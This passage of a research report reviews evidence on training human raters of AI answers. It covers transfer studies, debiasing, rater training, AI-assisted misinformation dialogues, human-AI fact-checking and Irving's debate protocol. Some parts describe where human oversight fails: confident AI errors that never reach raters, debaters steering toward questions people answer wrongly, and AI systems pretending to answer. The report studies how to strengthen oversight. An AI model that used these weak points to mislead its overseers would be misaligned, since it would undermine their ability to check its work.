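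Testing for a difference on all five tests also makes a false positive more likely. Requiring significance at the 1% level on each test is a simple correction, but it raises the number of raters needed to detect a five-point difference to about 200 per group. Researchers could avoid the larger sample by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the contract law scores of raters given accuracy training in one subject against those of the suspicion-only group.

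The calculation also assumes that the questions are typical of their kind. If all the raters judged the same 20 contract answers, a few odd questions could decide the result. Researchers could instead prepare 200 questions for each test and give each rater a random 20. The drug-approval test may need more than 200.

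## What kind of training gives transfer the best chance?

Even if practice on medical answers did not improve raters' accuracy on contract law, a better-designed course might. Trainers could draw the practice items from several subjects, state the method raters should use, or make raters argue against an answer before accepting it. Nobody appears to have compared these designs for rating AI answers, but psychologists have tested each of them on other tasks.

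### Several subjects and a stated rule

People often fail to notice that a method they know fits a new problem, as Babadimas and colleagues suspected of their petroleum students. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, tested ways to prevent this. Their participants first read stories such as one about a general who splits an army into small groups and sends them to a fortress along separate roads. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when any beam strong enough to kill the tumour would also damage the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is like the one in the stories, because the doctor can aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions.

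When people had read only one story, adding a statement of its principle did not help them solve the tumour problem. Comparing two stories helped, and adding the statement then helped a lot. People could probably tell from the second story which details did not matter.

A rater course could present the disease-test question alongside the credit-card fraud-alarm question and state the rule they share, which is to check how rare the condition is before trusting a positive result. Trainees would then grade an answer about plagiarism-detection software without a reminder of the rule.

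Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems*, provide some of the best evidence that a stated rule can transfer. They taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is a more reliable guide than a small one. Participants studied the rule, worked examples, or both. All three groups then used the rule in everyday problems more often than untrained people did, and the group that studied both did best. In another experiment, each participant saw examples of only one type of problem, but the training helped about as much with the other types.

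Raters could use this rule in many subjects. Suppose an AI claims that a treatment works because six of eight patients recovered. If half of all patients recover untreated, there is a 14% chance that at least six of eight would have recovered anyway. If 60 of 80 patients had recovered, the chance would be less than one in 100,000. The same reasoning applies when an AI recommends a teaching method after a trial with eight pupils.

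The researchers also telephoned students on a statistics course, supposedly for an opinion poll about sport. On some questions, students called at the end of term reasoned more statistically than those called at the start, although nothing in the call reminded them of the course. In a 1991 follow-up, however, Fong and Nisbett found that some of the transfer faded. People learned the rule through examples about either sports or ability tests, and immediately afterwards they did about equally well on both subjects. Two weeks later they did worse on the subject they hadn't practised, though still better than untrained people. Testing raters only on the day of their training would therefore overstate how well the transfer lasts.

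These experiments taught one rule and tested it on problems where it was useful. Raters need many such rules and have to know when each one applies.

### Arguing against an answer

Another method is to teach raters to look for reasons an answer might be wrong. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave people with firm views on the death penalty two studies that pointed in opposite directions. Asking participants to be fair did little to stop them from favouring the study that supported their side. They favoured it much less when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. Raters can ask this about an AI's evidence without an answer key. But participants had the instruction in front of them as they read, so the experiment doesn't show that the habit lasts.

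Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether the effects of training last. Participants learned about biases such as confirmation bias from either a video or a computer game that added practice and personal feedback. The games reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by about 19% or more both times. Bias also fell on types of problem that the training had not covered.

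A follow-up test of bias may remind people of their training in a way that ordinary work does not, so Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) used an unannounced test in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The 290 graduate students in the study solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Some happened to receive the training before the case and others after it. Those already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option, the one that fitted the hypothesis the case first suggested.

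This result is encouraging, but the better choice in the case was also the more cautious one, so students who had only become warier would have done better too. The students' written reasons do suggest that they tested the hypothesis less one-sidedly. A second case in which the cautious choice was wrong would have provided stronger evidence. The researchers also relied on the course timetable rather than random assignment.

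Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed research on bias training and found only twelve adequate studies of whether the benefits last. Only one showed signs of transfer to a different context, and they concluded that there was not enough evidence to expect bias training to improve decisions in real life.

Practice in arguing against answers can also make people more doubtful without making them more accurate, as seems to have happened to Kelly and Mandel's intelligence analysts. Trainers can reduce this risk by including plenty of correct answers in the exercise and giving credit only for objections that hold up. Raters still have to know enough to tell a sound objection from a weak one.

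### What happened when managers learned to rate staff

Personnel psychologists have been training people to rate job performance for decades. Early courses warned trainees about typical errors such as leniency, which is rating everyone too highly, and halo, where a good overall impression raises the scores for every separate quality. This rater error training reduced those errors, but several early experiments found that it had almost no effect on accuracy.

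For example, a trainee who has been warned about halo might give an employee 5, 4 and 3 out of 5 for planning, leadership and tact when the employee deserves 5 on all three, because identical scores look suspicious. These ratings show less halo but are less accurate. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of rating error and measures of accuracy. Similarly, a warning about confident wording could lead AI raters to mark down correct answers for sounding sure.

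Frame-of-reference training instead teaches all raters the same standard. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, the trainer defines each quality and describes what good and poor performance look like. Trainees rate a recorded example, compare their scores, and learn what score each quality should have received and why.

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), a meta-analysis, compared four kinds of rater training and found that frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found a smaller average gain of 0.50. A gain of that size would make the average trainee more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters.

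Training in observation also did well in the 1994 analysis. *Teaching raters to see* describes such courses, in which raters practise picking out relevant behaviour and separating what they saw from what they inferred. According to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, the analysis found gains of 0.77 standard deviations in rating accuracy and 0.49 in observation accuracy, but few researchers have studied this method. A version for AI answers might have raters mark each factual claim and the evidence for it before giving a verdict.

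The "true" scores in this research are expert opinions. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, had 14 expert judges rate each performance carefully, then measured 146 college students' ratings against the experts' average. The experts agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.97, but trainees who learn the experts' standard will score as more accurate whether or not that standard is right.

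Roch and colleagues found that frame-of-reference training most improved two kinds of accuracy, which were accuracy about what the person had actually done and a measure called Borman's differential accuracy. Differential accuracy is calculated separately for each quality, as the correlation between a rater's scores and the true scores across the people being rated. If three employees deserve 2, 3 and 4, a rater who gives them 3, 4 and 5 has a perfect correlation despite being too generous. A general shift towards harsher or kinder ratings can't raise this measure, so trainees must have become better at telling strong performances from weak ones.

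In *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, doctors who attended a 90-minute workshop graded more strictly than untrained doctors but no more accurately. At the workshop, they scored and discussed four recordings. Four days later, all 21 doctors in the study graded 242 medical students' physical examinations from videos.

Practice and feedback may matter more than teaching raters the standard. When researchers tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately, practicing ratings repeatedly improved accuracy, and feedback improved it further. Teaching raters the standard made them agree more with each other but did not make them more accurate.

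For AI raters, frame-of-reference training makes the most sense where a project has a sound standard, such as what a source must contain to support a claim. The workplace studies usually tested people by having them score new recordings on the same qualities they had just learned to score, so a rater moving from medicine to law would need a standard that fits both fields.

### A workshop for pupils

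In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a course that was deliberately unrelated to the science problems in the final test. In a two-hour workshop, French pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

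Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
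| Sensitivity to incomplete prompts (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop changed what pupils did in a subject they had not practised, and the clearest change was that they asked more follow-up questions. It is less certain that they became better at spotting a bad prompt, since the difference in d′ could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that pupils became more willing to act on doubts they already had.

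The pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct, which is closer to a rater's work. The workshop group's verdicts depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, as they should have. But the comparison included only cases where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt. The workshop group had already rejected more of the bad prompts, so the groups' remaining cases may not have been comparable.

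The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test. They also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. A brief course can therefore change habits for a few days, but there is little evidence that it improves how well people judge AI answers.

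### A month of conversations with an AI

People might learn by discussing their mistakes with an AI instead of attending a course. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, which argued for the correct verdict and cited evidence from the web. Afterwards they judged new items alone.

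While the AI helped, accuracy rose an average of 21 percentage points. But participants did not get better at judging news by themselves. At the start of the last session, before any help, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the new items they judged right after the conversations, accuracy fell 15.3 points between the first session and the last.

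This drop came almost entirely from fake items. The researchers estimate that accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points from each session to the next, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Participants seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, because if they had only become more trusting, they would also have accepted more of the real items.

Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the AI, but the study had no group that judged the same news without AI. Participants may instead have been tired after the conversations or bored by the final session, or the later items may have been harder. The study also tells us little about intensive practice, because each person discussed only twelve items in a month. It does show that being told the right answer, with convincing reasons, is not enough to build a skill. About a quarter of participants came to feel that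 the AI was teaching them, even though the group's scores did not improve.

The style of conversation might matter. In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry recommends an AI that asks questions rather than one that supplies answers. The study only slightly supports this advice. Guiding questions were associated with better unaided judgments of fake news afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047), but the researchers examined up to 21 conversation strategies, so about one should reach this level by chance. Accuracy during the conversation was much worse when the AI played devil's advocate, but this happened in only six of the cases analysed. The AI supplied the counterarguments in those cases, so they are weak evidence about the effect of training raters to find their own.

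A cautious trainer would have raters commit to a verdict and mark the suspected flaw before they see any explanation. Otherwise the AI does the checking that raters need to practise.

### Sending only some answers to people

Some researchers would rather change the procedure than train the raters. A project can let an AI judge most answers and send people only the ones they are likely to judge better than the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the company's chatbot (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Raters and an AI with a search engine judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of specially trained fact-checkers.

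The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers treated the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the human raters' majority vote instead. If s is the share of items that go to people, h is human accuracy on those items and m is the AI's, then

gain over the AI alone = s × (h − m).

People received 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total. They judged 71.3% of those correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points.

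| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Raters alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with uncertain items sent to raters | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |
| Later round, uncertain items sent to practised raters | 90.3% |
| Later round, practised raters seeing the evidence | 90.5% |

Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, and only search results with selected quotations reliably improved accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. The search results and quotations helped raters when the AI's own verdict was right and did not reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the AI was right but significantly worse where it was wrong. Arguments for both verdicts did not help in this experiment.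 A bonus for accuracy did not help either, so lack of effort was probably not the main problem.

After practice, individual raters without help scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences in the later round, up from 67.3% before. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything the AI had produced lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Some of the 91.3% result may also have come from practice, because that round was open to everyone who had taken part before.

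This improvement is not evidence of transfer, because the researchers reused the same sentences, which some raters may have seen before, and because the less able raters may have left. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to report the results, which probably inflated the results slightly.

Sending only uncertain items to people also misses the errors an AI makes with high confidence. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so no rater would see them. On the other hand, raters see a much higher share of difficult cases, which could help them stay attentive. AISI raises the problem that auditors find this hard when nearly everything is fine.

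This procedure still needs raters who are more accurate than the AI on items that are hard for the AI, and an answer key to check whether they are. As AI systems improve, fewer raters will meet that standard without training.

### Designing a debate that tolerates mistakes

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute explores a more ambitious way to work with fallible raters. Two AI systems debate a hard question by dividing it into many small ones, and people answer only some of those. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of the possible questions, but that nobody knows which.

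One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If people are wrong no more often than that, Bob could pick exactly the questions they get wrong. In the idealised version, with unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her case would survive any set of errors that size. The procedure therefore rejects every argument that depends too heavily on a few answers, without having to find the errors.

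An error rate is hard to interpret because it depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people would answer 1,000 out of 100,000 ordinary questions wrongly, an error rate of 1%. If trained debaters steer the discussion so that half of the questions come from those 1,000, the error rate in the debate is at least 50%. Irving points out that good performance on ordinary questions would then not guarantee safety.

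The rule may also reject good arguments. Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, worried that a narrow dispute might depend on a tiny fraction of the possible questions. If there are a million questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overturn 10,000 answers. An argument about one statute might use only 50 answers, so Bob could overturn them all.

Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no answer key. Irving suggested giving some questions to larger, more expert teams with more time, and comparing the results. He also suggested raising ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lowering it a little. He admitted that the second method "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how much error the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

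So even this approach needs raters who are right most of the time on the questions that debaters choose to ask. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the things debate needs to work. Training could supply some of it if the practice items came from real debates rather than ordinary questions. Separately, Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a cause. For example, ten small answers that all rely on one faulty data set may look like ten independent confirmations.

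Simple changes to the procedure can also help raters use the ability they have. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions throughout.

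They also propose giving up on the kinds of question that people judge badly, and preventing AI systems from pretending to answer them. Raters would then need to recognise when a question is beyond them, which trainers could teach by making "I can't judge this" a possible verdict. The scoring would affect when raters choose it. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns nothing. Raters gain by answering whenever they think they are more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong verdict loses 3 points, they gain by answering only above 75%. A trainer can set the penalty to match the harm that a wrong label would do, but the rule works only if raters can estimate their chance of being right reasonably well.
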